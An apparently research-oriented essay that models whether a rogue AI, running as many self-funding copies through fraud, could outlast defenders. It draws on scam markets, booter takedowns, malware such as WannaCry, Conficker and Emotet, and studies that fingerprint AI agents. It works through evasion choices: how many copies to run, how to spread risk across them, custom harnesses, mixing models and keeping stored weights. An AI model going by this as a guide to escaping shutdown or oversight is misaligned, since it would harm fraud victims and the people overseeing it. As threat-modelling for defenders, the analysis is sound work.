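LockBit was a gang that supplied ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2024 an international police operation called Cronos took action against it, and Vu and colleagues mention that LockBit resurfaced just one week later. The booter data show that a quick return doesn't make a takedown a complete failure. More than half of the booters from the first wave also resurfaced, most of them within days, but they had lost most of their visitors. A gang can put up a new website in a week without winning back the criminals who used to work with it. LockBit's return therefore shows little more than that police hadn't removed everyone who could run it.

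### One phone network and more than 800 arrests

Operation Venetic began when police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals, and read messages that its users thought were private. The operation produced so many arrests because drug dealers who had never met, and who worked for rival groups, had bought the same kind of phone and were exposed together.

Engineers would recognise this as a shared failure. The evidence that drug markets soon recovered is thin. van Elteren and colleagues cite huge narcotics seizures in Rotterdam a few months later and a return to record levels in British drug markets, but they did not measure the recovery themselves. Seizures are also an ambiguous measure of trade, since they can rise because smugglers are sending more drugs or because police are better at finding them. They do prove that people were still shipping drugs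 in bulk.

Criminals share many other services. Some small booters can't launch attacks themselves and pass their customers' orders to a larger booter. In Vu and colleagues' data, ten suppliers received 97% of the automated requests that reached the seized sites, though the researchers couldn't tell how many came from other booters and how many from individual customers. Booters have also depended on ordinary companies. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to them, which cut their income sharply until they switched to cryptocurrency.

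Fraud depends even more strikingly on two companies, Telegram and Tether. Huione, Tudou and Xinbi competed with one another, but all three ran on Telegram and took payment in Tether's currency. If Telegram banned every guarantee marketplace and kept banning the replacements, or if Tether froze the wallets they use, it would disrupt all of them at once. RUSI's commentary urges regulators to require this. But when asked why it had let Xinbi return, Telegram said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee marketplaces because they give Chinese users a way around limits on moving money abroad.

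Criminals do suffer shared failures, and one company's decision could cause another, so the objection to the argument from ordinary crime can't rest on the idea that they never do. They are protected because they can usually do without any particular service. A launderer who loses Telegram still has his bank accounts, customers and knowledge of the trade, and he can take them to another app. Booter owners seem to have started spreading their risk after the first seizures, since fewer of the domains that police took in the second wave had US registrations. A copy of an AI can also change its messaging app or bank, but it can't replace its weights with another AI's and remain the same AI.

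### Weak enforcement, protective states and structure

Scam compounds might survive because fraud is easy to rebuild, or because the authorities never really tried to stop it. If official protection explains their survival, they are poor evidence for how long an AI without protectors would last.

There is plenty of evidence that officials in Cambodia protect scammers. Chen Zhi advised two prime ministers and gave the government more than $18 million, Asia Sentinel reports. The US State Department's 2025 report on human trafficking described senior officials and business elites as reportedly benefiting from scams. Cambodia denies that its senior officials are complicit, although it has taken action against 15 officials and law enforcement officers suspected of helping scammers. In The Star's *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown* (2026), Julia Dickson of the Center for Strategic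 and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the crackdowns "quite performative" and suggests that someone may be warning key people before the raids.

In 2019 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, announced a ban on online gambling, apparently under pressure from China. The seaside town of Sihanoukville emptied, and an estimated 450,000 Chinese people had left Cambodia by 2020. Soon afterwards criminal gangs were running huge compounds there again. Jason Tower of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group in Geneva, expects an attempt to repeat this. He told DW that senior figures are waiting for the government to declare "mission accomplished" so that they can establish a new normal.

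Chen lost most of his known fortune and then his freedom, and My Casino emptied after its alleged boss was in custody. Both were among the best-connected people in the business, but their protection lapsed and their operations collapsed quickly once China and the United States put enough pressure on Cambodia. Large compounds probably need a patron because they house thousands of people and neighbours can hardly miss them.

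But protection can't be the full explanation, because booters had little of it and attacks still returned to normal in about six weeks. Police in three countries worked together to close the sites, and the American companies that handled their domains cooperated. Booter operators have gone to prison in all three countries. Police were limited mainly by jurisdiction. They left one large booter to the authorities elsewhere because its hosting and domain were outside the United States.

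The number of DDoS attacks depended heavily on demand. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, though the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended. This cheap appeal to customers appears to have worked for longer than taking down half the sellers did. Police can't reduce fraud this way, because fraud victims aren't willing customers.

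A booter is also far easier to restart than a scam compound. It needs a domain name and a few hours of work, while a compound needs buildings, guards and a supply of workers. Honest and persistent policing in Cambodia would therefore probably do more lasting damage to fraud than the seizures did to booters, but it would be less likely to end fraud altogether. The smaller operations now appearing in houses and flats need less protection than a compound, and some of the networks behind them already work across several countries.

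Structure seems to keep the market going, while protection seems to decide which large operations survive in it. Xinbi has both advantages. It can draw on merchants from two defunct rivals, and it operates openly on Telegram even though Britain sanctioned it in March 2026.

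## Calculating survival when one discovery may end everything

Xinbi was soon trading again after Telegram banned its channels, because the ban left its merchants and customers free to regroup. A rogue AI might recover from a discovery in the same way, or it might lose every copy at once. A simple model can show how much its chance of survival depends on which of these happens. Nobody has measured the probabilities for an AI, so the ones below are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

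### One cell or many

Suppose a rogue AI runs as N cells, each with its own hardware, money and accounts. Each month, defenders discover each cell with probability p, and discovering one doesn't make them more likely to discover another. Usually the AI loses only the cell they found, and it replaces that cell immediately. But with probability q, a discovery leads to the loss of every cell.

For a particular cell to bring down the network in a given month, defenders must discover it and the discovery must be fatal to the rest. The probability of both is p × q. The network survives the month if this happens to none of its N cells, so:

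monthly survival = (1 − pq)^N

The chance of surviving a year is this number to the power of 12.

The first section gave the example of a fraud market where police catch every offender after a month. In that market p is 1 but q is 0, so the market always survives. A lone AI whose discovery is fatal has N = 1 and q = 1. If defenders have a 20% chance of discovering it each month, its chance of surviving a year is 0.8^12, or about 7%.

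Here are some other combinations, all with p = 0.2:

| Cells (N) | Chance that a discovery is fatal to all (q) | Survives a month | Survives a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 7% |
| 10 | 1 | 11% | Almost never |
| 10 | 0.1 | 82% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 98% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 82% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 98% | 79% |

When every discovery is fatal, ten cells are much worse than one, because defenders need to find only one and have ten chances a month to do it. Survival depends roughly on N × p × q, the expected number of fatal discoveries per month, so a hundred cells with q = 0.01 do about as well as ten with q = 0.1.

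In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used similar reasoning to test conspiracy theories. He assumed that a leak by any member exposes the whole conspiracy, so q is 1, and estimated the chance of a leak from three real scandals. The lowest estimate, about four in a million per person per year, came from the US surveillance programme PRISM. The highest, from a scandal over FBI forensics, was 60 times as high. A thousand people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 170 years at the lowest rate and about three years at the highest.

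Even a tiny p won't keep a secret safe if the group is very large. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the lowest rate again and found that a secret shared by roughly 887,000 drug company employees would have even odds of coming out within 11 weeks.

His estimates of p are rough. All three scandals came to light, and his sample can't include conspiracies that nobody has exposed, which would make p too high. He also counted whole workforces as conspirators, which would make p too low.

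### When extra cells help

A lone AI whose discovery is fatal survives a month with probability 1 − p. A network of N cells survives with probability (1 − pq)^N, which is close to 1 − Npq when p is small. The network therefore does better than the lone AI if Npq is less than p, which means q must be below about 1/N.

Ten cells improve the odds of survival only if fewer than about one discovery in ten is fatal to the rest. For a hundred cells, the limit is about one in a hundred. At p = 0.2, the exact limit for ten cells is 11%, which is why ten cells with q = 0.1 survive a year slightly more often than a lone AI in the table.

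A criminal ecosystem needs a very low q because it has so many members. If a fraud market had 1,000 crews and police raided each with probability 0.2 a month, it would survive a year with 95% probability only if fewer than one raid in 47,000 led to the end of every crew. Real fraud markets probably meet this condition easily, since it is hard to think of any raid that would reveal every crew, let alone put them all out of action.

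The 1/N rule assumes that each cell runs as much risk as a lone AI would. But an AI could divide the same amount of work among its cells. If each of ten cells commits a tenth as many frauds and therefore faces a tenth of the risk, p falls to 0.02. With q = 0.1, the network has a 79% chance of surviving a year, against 9% when every cell does a full workload. Even with q = 1, the network is at least as likely to survive as a lone AI. In practice the risk would probably fall by less than nine tenths, because every cell still needs its own accounts and hardware, which someone could notice even if the cell did very little.

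The result also changes if an AI wants to avoid its own deletion rather than preserve the network. With ten cells, p = 0.2 and q = 0.01, the network has a 79% chance of lasting the year, but any particular cell has only a 5.5% chance. That is slightly worse than the 7% it would have alone, because it can now also be deleted after defenders discover another cell.

### Shared failure in machines

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose a power plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood or a maintenance error, both fail about one time in 1,000.

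That tenth is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from events affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default method for handling common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. Duplication hasn't eliminated these failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the important contributors to risk in commercial nuclear plants.

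An AI's cells also have a beta factor. Defenders may remove one cell on its own, or a fatal discovery somewhere in the network may end every cell at once. At the break-even point, a cell is about equally likely to be lost either way, so the beta factor is roughly one half.

For comparison, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) scores nuclear plant control systems in eight categories. The worst score in every category gives a beta factor of 0.3, and the best score in every category gives 0.001. If ten AI cells had a beta factor of 0.3, q would be about 0.04. At p = 0.2, the network would then have a 37% chance of lasting a year, compared with 7% for the lone AI.

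This gives only a sense of scale. Engineers try to stop one fault from disabling all the equipment, while defenders would try to use one discovery to shut down every cell. A rogue AI's cells also run on the same weights, so they may share weaknesses that separate machines would not.

### The two steps in a fatal discovery

For one discovery to end everything, defenders must learn enough from it to find the other cells, and then they must shut those cells down. So q is the product of two probabilities:

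q = e × s

where e is the chance that one discovery exposes the rest, and s is the chance that defenders shut down the rest once they are exposed. Later sections supply the evidence on each.

An AI needs only one of e and s to be low. With ten cells, it breaks even if defenders always find the other cells but shut them all down only one time in ten, or if they find them only one time in ten but then always shut them all down. It also breaks even if e is 0.5 and s is 0.2. In case A, where a model runs only on its developer's servers, both e and s could be close to 1.

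The value of s may fall quickly as the network grows, because defenders have to remove every cell. Suppose they know where all the cells are and have an independent 95% chance of removing each one. After discovering one cell in a network of ten, they have a 0.95^9, or 63%, chance of removing all nine others. In a network of 100, their chance of removing all 99 others is less than 1%. Even if every discovery exposes every cell, q is about 0.006 for the larger network, which is below the break-even point of 0.01.

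Extra cells can therefore help a large network even where they would hurt a small one, but only if defenders must remove the cells one by one. If the cells all rely on one account or one company, a single decision can stop them all. After a nearly complete shutdown, the few remaining cells must rebuild the network before defenders reach them too.

### Growth and the risk of dying out

Whether a few remaining cells can rebuild the network depends on how fast they start new cells and how fast defenders remove them. Suppose each cell starts new ones at an average rate of b per month, defenders remove each cell independently at an average rate of d per month, and, for now, no single discovery brings down the rest. If b is no greater than d, the network eventually dies out. If b is greater than d, the network tends to grow, but bad luck can still wipe it out while it has only a few cells.

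Let x be the chance that one cell and all its descendants die out. The first thing that happens to the cell is either its removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the founding of a second cell, with probability b/(b + d). After that, both cells' lines have to die out, which happens with probability x². So:

x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × x²

The two solutions are 1 and d/b, and when b is greater than d, the correct one is d/b. A network that starts with n cells dies out only if all n lines do, so its chance of dying out is (d/b)^n.

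With b = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the network's chance of dying out is 67% if it starts from one cell and 1.7% if it starts from ten. A lone cell that escapes a shutdown would therefore probably fail to rebuild the network, while ten would almost certainly succeed.

Epidemiologists use the same formula for the chance that an outbreak dies out. Researchers used it during the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic to estimate whether the virus would spread in Nigeria if it arrived there (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020, *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*). The formula assumes that there are plenty of people left to infect and that each chain of infection grows or dies out independently. For an AI, this means that there is plenty of hardware to rent and plenty of victims to defraud, and that discovering one cell doesn't lead defenders to another.

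If some discoveries are fatal to the whole network, growth can shorten its life. Baake, Cordero and colleagues (2024), in *Killing versus catastrophes in birth-death processes and an application to population genetics*, study a population whose risk of sudden extinction rises in proportion to its size. Applying their rates to the example above, with ten cells at the start and one discovery in a hundred fatal to all, gives these results:

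| Chance of surviving | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cells that only replace their losses | 79% | 62% | 49% |
| Ten cells that grow (b = 0.3, d = 0.2) | 63% | 20% | 4% |

The growing network is larger each year, so defenders have more cells to discover and more chances to make a fatal discovery. What counts is the total number of cell-months, where one cell running for one month is one cell-month. (Grimes's first formula gave wrong answers for conspiracies whose membership changes over time, which Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed by adding up the risk at each moment.)

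As long as q stays fixed above zero, the network can't survive forever, however much it grows. Karlin and Tavaré's *The Galton-Watson process with killing* (1984) shows that a population facing this kind of risk must eventually either die out gradually or end all at once.

But q might fall as the network grows, as it did when defenders had to remove cells one by one. The network's survival then depends on how fast q falls. Van Doorn and Zeifman (2005) point out in *Extinction probability in a birth–death process with killing* that extinction is certain if the total risk of sudden death never drops below some positive level. If that level is 1% a month, for instance, the network has at most a 30% chance of lasting ten years, however large it becomes. To have any chance of lasting indefinitely, its total risk would have to shrink towards zero as it grows, so q would have to fall faster than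 1/N.

A discovery can also expose some cells but not others. *A model for an epidemic with contact tracing and cluster isolation* (Bertoin, 2022) analyses an epidemic in which health workers can trace only some infections. When they detect a case, they isolate everyone connected to it by traceable infections. An AI would face the same situation if defenders could trace some new cells, for example by a payment from the cell that founded them.

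The epidemic can survive only if people pass on untraceable infections faster than health workers detect cases. Traceable infections don't help the epidemic survive. They make a cluster larger, so it produces new clusters faster, but health workers also find the cluster faster, and the two effects cancel out.

With b = 0.3 and d = 0.2, a network is certain to die out if defenders can trace a third or more of its new cells. If they can trace a fifth, the probability of dying out rises from 67% to 83% for a network that starts with one cell, and from 1.7% to 16% for one that starts with ten untraceable cells. So an AI that founds new cells carelessly may gain nothing from growing quickly.

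### How careful a lone AI would have to be

An AI that can't keep q low might do better to run as one cell and try never to be discovered. Suppose it commits 100 frauds, each with the same chance r of leading to a discovery that ends the AI. It survives them all with probability (1 − r)^100. For a 95% chance of survival, r must be about 0.05%, or roughly 1 in 2,000. If r is 1%, the chance of survival is only 37%.

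Human offenders as a group don't need to be nearly as careful. If 100 people each commit one fraud with a 1% risk of being caught, police catch one of them on average and the other 99 carry on.

However, a lone AI may not need to commit 100 frauds. By the first section's figures, three average frauds would pay for an instance that needs ten GPUs for a year, and a hundred would pay for about 45 such instances. The AI would have a 95% chance of surviving three frauds if each carried a 1.7% risk of discovery.

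An AI that only wants to cover its costs can therefore take much greater risks per fraud than one that wants to expand. But this calculation probably makes the AI look safer than it is. The fraudster keeps less than the victim loses, and a few very large losses may raise the average. Most people a fraudster contacts also don't pay, and any of them might report the attempt.

### The weakest assumptions

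All these calculations treat p as constant, but both sides would learn. If a lone AI starts with p = 0.2 and gets better at hiding, so that p falls by a tenth each month, its chance of surviving a year rises from 7% to 21%. If defenders improve instead and p rises by a tenth each month, that chance falls to 0.4%. Some criminals do learn, since the booter owners whom police raided twice reopened faster the second time. Defenders of AI systems might learn faster than police do, because what they learn from one cell may apply to every other cell running the same weights.

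For the same reason, discoveries may not be independent. If defenders invent a way to recognise the AI's network traffic, they might find many cells in the same week without any cell leading them to another. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) describes a model by Atwood that can represent this. The model includes independent failures, shocks that each component may or may not survive, and "lethal shocks" that stop every component. If a shock has a 90% chance of removing each of ten cells, it has a 35% chance of removing all ten, even if q is zero.

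A lethal shock can happen without a discovery. A developer might withdraw a model for commercial reasons, without knowing that some of its copies had gone rogue, and in case A this would end them all. If this had a 2% chance of happening each month, the AI would have at most a 78% chance of lasting a year, however many cells it had.

Assuming instant replacement overstates the AI's chance of survival. If lost cells are never replaced, ten cells with p = 0.2 have only a 51% chance that at least one survives the year, even when discovering one cell never brings down the others. A real AI's chance would fall between these two cases, since it would need time and money to set up each new cell and might need to defraud more people to pay for it.

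Uncertainty about the inputs also changes the answer. Suppose someone thinks that p for a lone AI is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. The AI has a 54% chance of surviving a year if p is 0.05 and almost no chance if p is 0.35, so its overall chance is about 27%. Using the average p of 0.2 would give only 7%.

The effect can be even larger with q. If q for a network of ten cells is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the network has about a 50% chance of lasting the year, but putting the average of 0.1 into the formula gives 9%. When q is uncertain, it is therefore better to calculate survival for each plausible value and average the results, weighted by how likely each value seems.

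## Whether finding one copy exposes the others

An AI with many copies can absorb losses the way the fraud market does only if defenders who find one copy learn little about the others. In the fraud market, an arrested caller can usually lead police to only a few other people.

For a single crime to lead defenders to the other copies, someone usually has to notice the crime, work out that an AI committed it, identify the model, and find out where the other copies are running. The last three steps determine e, the chance that one discovery exposes the rest. If each of those three succeeds half the time, e is about 0.13, which is close to the break-even point for a network of ten cells even if defenders always shut down what they find.

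Defenders can sometimes skip steps. If a hosting company inspects a rented machine because of an unpaid bill and finds a model's weights, it learns at once that an AI is involved and probably which one.

### Noticing the crime and suspecting an AI

Most fraud victims never report it, so many of an AI's frauds would probably go unnoticed. Copies that use the same script are easier to notice, because fifty complaints with the same wording suggest a single operation. But a scam compound can also give all its callers the same script, so matching complaints don't show that an AI is responsible.

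The victim of an online fraud mostly sees messages, which a person could have written. Even proof that a model wrote them wouldn't show that a rogue AI committed the fraud, since a human fraudster can use a model to write messages.

Websites have better evidence, because they can record how visitors move the mouse and how long they pause. Researchers have long used such signals to tell people from automated programs, and have recently used them to tell people from AI agents too. But many people now send AI agents to shop or look things up for them, so a website has no reason to report every agent it detects.

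Often nobody tries to find out who was behind a fraud. A bank can stop the loss by closing the account after a complaint, without knowing whether a person or an AI controlled it. If it was an AI, it loses that account and opens another, and the other copies are unaffected.

### Identifying the model

If someone suspects an AI, its behaviour may reveal which model it is. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script recorded every click, scroll and key press. They trained a classifier on some of the recordings, tested it on others, and scored it with F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's sessions and rarely attributes other models' sessions to it.

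The classifier's scores ranged from 45% to 96% across models, while guessing would have scored about 7%. It relied mainly on timing, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much the pauses varied. It also needed a fairly long visit, with an average score of 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

These scores depend on the harness, the software that turns a model's output into clicks and keystrokes. When the researchers trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its score fell almost to the level of guessing. Training on recordings from both harnesses restored it to 74% to 81%. A rogue AI could write its own harness, and defenders would have no recordings of it to train on.

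That changes once they capture a working copy, because they can then run its software, make as many recordings as they like and retrain the classifier in seconds. The classifier might then recognise other copies that use the same harness, even if those copies have never had contact with the captured one.

An AI that changes how its copies behave is likewise safer only until defenders get hold of a copy that behaves in the new way. Random delays between actions sharply reduced the classifier's score, but retraining it on recordings with such delays recovered most of the loss. When the researchers told the models to follow a fixed browsing procedure on one set of shopping tasks, the score fell from 92% to 44%, then rose to 96% after retraining.

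The classifier did much worse with models it had never seen. It was usually somewhat better than chance at flagging them as unfamiliar, but with Seed-2.0-Lite, the model with the 96% score, it was worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. This weakness would matter if the rogue AI were a model its developer had never released, because nobody outside the company would have recordings of it.

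Fraud often takes place in a chat app, where no website can record clicks. Police could pose as a victim and ask the suspected AI questions designed to reveal its model. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite earlier work that used this method to tell apart 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. An AI wary of police might refuse to answer. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes a related method that examines the commands an agent sends to its software tools and the errors that come back. Someone chatting with a scammer can't see these commands or errors, and the method can only choose from a list of known models.

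Even identifying an agent's model perfectly may not narrow the search much. Suppose a shop's website gets 100,000 visits a month from agents that run one popular model, and ten of the visits come from the rogue AI. With a perfect classifier, the shop could tell that all 100,000 visits came from the same model, but not which ten came from the rogue AI.

What defenders gain from knowing the model depends on who holds the weights. In case A, where the model runs only on its developer's servers, a developer that keeps logs can search them for the text of a fraudulent message and find the account that requested it. It can then look for other accounts with the same payment card or the same instructions. An AI could make this harder by using several companies' models, since each company would see only part of its activity.

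In case B, where copies of a closed model run on outside machines, investigators can check a suspicious message against the developer's logs. If they are confident that the model wrote it and the developer has no record of it, a copy is probably running somewhere else. Neither method works in case C, because identifying the open-weight model that committed a fraud does little to help investigators find out who was running it or where.

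### Copies are more alike than accomplices

People in a fraud crew make different mistakes. One caller brags to his friends, while another reuses an old phone number. Copies of an AI run on the same weights, so if one makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too when they face the same situation.

Research on different models suggests how strong this effect could be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

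Models from the same company agreed more often. Two of Meta's models, one of which appears to build on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Copies of a single model are even more closely related, though they don't always respond identically because a model chooses its words partly at random. But Kim and colleagues cite work that found that programs written by one model varied less than the programs it had learned from, and that changing the model's randomness settings or instructions didn't fix this.

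People's mistakes seem to be much less alike than AI models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though it takes that range from earlier research.

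An AI might become more like a human gang by running its cells on several different models, but this would help less than one might expect because different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model, even though for 98% of the questions at least one model answered correctly. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so mixing models may offer even less protection as models improve.

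None of these models was trying to hide, and mistakes on exams and forecasts may not predict mistakes in opening bank accounts or renting servers. When different models make the same mistakes, those mistakes also can't be used to tell the models apart, so investigators could easily catch several copies by their shared mistakes and still have trouble identifying the model.

### From similar behaviour to a location

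One copy's behaviour can help a company find other copies in its own records. If a copy is caught because it opened a dozen accounts within a minute, its bank can look for other customers who did the same. But the bank can't see accounts at other banks, and it may not know where these customers' computers are. A website that recognises a copy sees an internet address, which may belong to an intermediary relaying the copy's traffic.

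To find undetected copies, defenders need something that connects them, such as a shared account, a payment from one cell to another, messages between copies or a server that all of them contact. Malware is useful evidence because it also consists of near-identical programs on many machines, and researchers have tracked some of it for years.

| | What the copies shared | What defenders could reach | What survived |
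|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | A program file, a Windows flaw and one web address | The web address | Altered versions that ignored the address |
| Conficker, from 2008 | A formula for choosing new web addresses every day | Nearly all of the addresses | Infected machines that its author could no longer control |
| Mozi, from 2019 | Lists of other infected devices | The devices, through the lists | Thousands of infected devices |
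| Emotet, taken down in 2021 | Control servers | The servers, and through them the infected machines | The code, its alleged leader and other gangs it had worked with |

### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. It locked victims' files and demanded $300 to release them. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and it reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

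Every copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. It shut itself down if it got an answer and attacked otherwise. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, explains the likely reason in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). Some of the sealed systems in which analysts study malware answer every request, even those to addresses that don't exist. An answer was therefore a sign that someone was probably studying the program.

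Hutchins noticed the address that afternoon and registered it. He routinely registered addresses that malware tried to contact so that he could count infections, and he didn't know that doing so would stop the worm. Copies all over the world now got a response from the address and shut down.

Hutchins could stop the infected machines without knowing where they were, because they all depended on one address. He also learned their internet addresses when they contacted his server. An AI in case A has a similar weakness, since every copy has to send its requests to the developer.

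The weakness was easy to remove, as Hutchins warned at the time. By 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) had reported a version that used a different address, which the company's researchers had just registered too. Other versions ignored the result of the check. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie examined 5.1 million attempted infections that the security company Sophos blocked in the last three months of 2018. They involved 12,481 different files, and the original appeared only 40 times. He obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for nearly 98% of the attempts, and all of them bypassed the check.

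Those files also had a damaged copy of the part that locks victims' data, so they spread without doing much harm. Few victims noticed them, which probably helped them last. The original hadn't disappeared either. Jamie Hankins, whom Mackenzie credits with registering the address alongside Hutchins, said the address prevented about 60 million attacks in June 2019 alone.

A scanner that looked only for the original WannaCry file would have missed almost every infection attempt in late 2018, because almost all of them used altered files. Similarly, a hosting company that searched its machines for an exact copy of a model's weights could miss a version with a few slightly changed numbers.

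### Conficker and Mozi

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, was harder to cut off from its author. Each infected machine used the same formula to generate 250 web addresses a day and tried to contact them for new instructions. The author had to register only one of them, while defenders had to block them all. But researchers worked out the formula and could calculate each day's addresses in advance. Microsoft, the organisations that manage web addresses and many security researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to block those addresses.

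The author responded within weeks. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, a new version generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. Each machine tried only 500 of them, so if the author had obtained one address, about 1% of the machines would have tried it that day, or 10,000 out of a million. The new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other, which blocking addresses could not prevent.

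The Conficker working group made small errors that let the worm's author update nearly a million machines to the new version. It otherwise achieved its main aim of keeping the author from controlling most of the infected machines, but it didn't eradicate the worm.

Defenders knew a great deal about where the remaining copies were because they ran servers at the blocked addresses and logged every machine that contacted them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used almost six years of these logs and found that nearly a million machines were still infected at the end, long after Conficker's authors had abandoned them. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, with no visible effect. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

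An internet address alone doesn't locate an infected computer, though. The logs contain 223 million addresses for 2009, far more than the 5 to 13 million computers thought to be infected late that year, in part because internet providers regularly give the same machine a new address. Only the provider can match an address to a customer. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers did nothing because a worm without a controller didn't seem dangerous enough to act on.

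Mozi, a network of infected routers, video recorders and similar devices, is an even clearer case of copies exposing each other. It has no central server. Each device keeps a list of 128 others and shares entries with any computer that requests them, without a password. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen queried an ordinary file-sharing server for devices whose identifiers looked like Mozi's, then queried each of those devices for more. This let them map much of the network from a single internet address.

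In late 2023 someone sent the infected devices a program that replaced Mozi and shut it down. Nobody knows whether Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities did it. Nearly two years later, Mohammed and colleagues still found about 12,500 infected devices a day, not far below the average of about 17,000 that other researchers counted in 2022. Nobody seems to be maintaining Mozi, but its copies keep infecting old devices that their owners have never updated.

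For both programs, finding some copies made it easy to find many more, but thousands of people owned the machines and few of them did anything about the copies. An AI's copies could also be easy to find and hard to remove, but only if their hardware had similarly many owners.

### Emotet

Emotet started in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details, and its operators later sold other criminals access to the machines they had infected. All those machines took orders from Emotet's servers. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries seized the servers, and The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, 'World's Most Dangerous Malware'* describes how they redirected the infected machines to servers that police controlled. Police then removed Emotet from the machines on 25 April. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*,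 this effectively wiped out the whole network.

Police therefore completed every step in the chain and removed almost every running copy. Yet Brad Duncan saw new emails carrying Emotet on 15 November (*Emotet Returns*, 2021). Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at Check Point traced its return to TrickBot, another gang's malware, which had begun installing Emotet on machines it had already infected. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the new program closely resembled the old one.

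Emotet came back after the police action against its machines because someone still had the code and another gang was willing to lend its own infected machines. The Hacker News reports that police were still trying to identify Emotet's alleged leader, known as "Odd", in June 2024. WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023) describes the revived network as silent and inactive by July 2023. Another criminal program, DanaBot, also returned with new servers in November 2025, six months after a police takedown, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025).

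For an AI, the equivalent of Emotet's code is a stored copy of its weights. A stored copy produces no messages or criminal activity to trace, so defenders could find every running copy and still miss it. But it also can't do anything until it is loaded onto suitable hardware. Emotet had people to restart it, while an AI acting alone would need a human accomplice or a program left running to load the weights.

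### Where the comparison with malware fails

Malware and a rogue AI differ mainly in the hardware they need. Conficker used little of a computer's processing power or bandwidth, which helped it go unnoticed, and Mozi runs on home routers. Neither program's operators had to pay for the machines. A large model needs GPUs. At the first section's figures of ten GPUs per copy and $1 an hour for each GPU, running one copy for every device Mozi has infected would cost about $1.1 billion a year.

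An AI that rents its hardware leaves a customer account and a payment record for every machine. If it steals computing time instead, the owner of the equipment is likely to notice the electricity bill or the missing capacity. Suitable machines are also much rarer than old Windows computers, so there are far fewer places to look. Running copies of a large model should therefore be easier to locate than copies of a worm, and a hosting company that finds one can switch it off. A smaller model would be easier to hide, though probably less capable.

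An AI might also adapt better than malware does. WannaCry's copies couldn't remove the check that was shutting them down, so a person had to edit the file. Conficker's author watched what defenders were doing and rewrote the worm to get around them. A capable AI could do the same for itself, and might look for a shared weakness before anyone exploited it, but its copies might all overlook the same weakness.

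A copy that finds a weakness also has to warn the others. If the copies can contact each other, defenders who capture one may be able to follow its messages to the rest, as researchers followed Mozi's lists from device to device. If they can't, each copy has to find the weakness itself.

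## Whether copies beyond the developer's reach could survive

Copies that run on the same weights may make the same mistakes, but a defender who recognises a mistake still needs access to the machine running the copy in order to remove it. In case A, that machine belongs to the developer. The counterargument from distributed replication is that an AI can leave the developer's machines, and that new copies may then appear faster than defenders remove old ones.

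### The exchange in 2024

Researchers argued about this in 2024 in the comments on *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. The essay claims that it would probably be too late to act once someone released or leaked a model that could pay for itself and adapt to avoid shutdown. People would already have shared the weights, so nobody could delete every copy, and the AI would need only one to survive. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies wouldn't be enough, because individuals could launch the model again and an agent could lie dormant on a private computer. Shutting down the internet to stop it would eventually starve cities.

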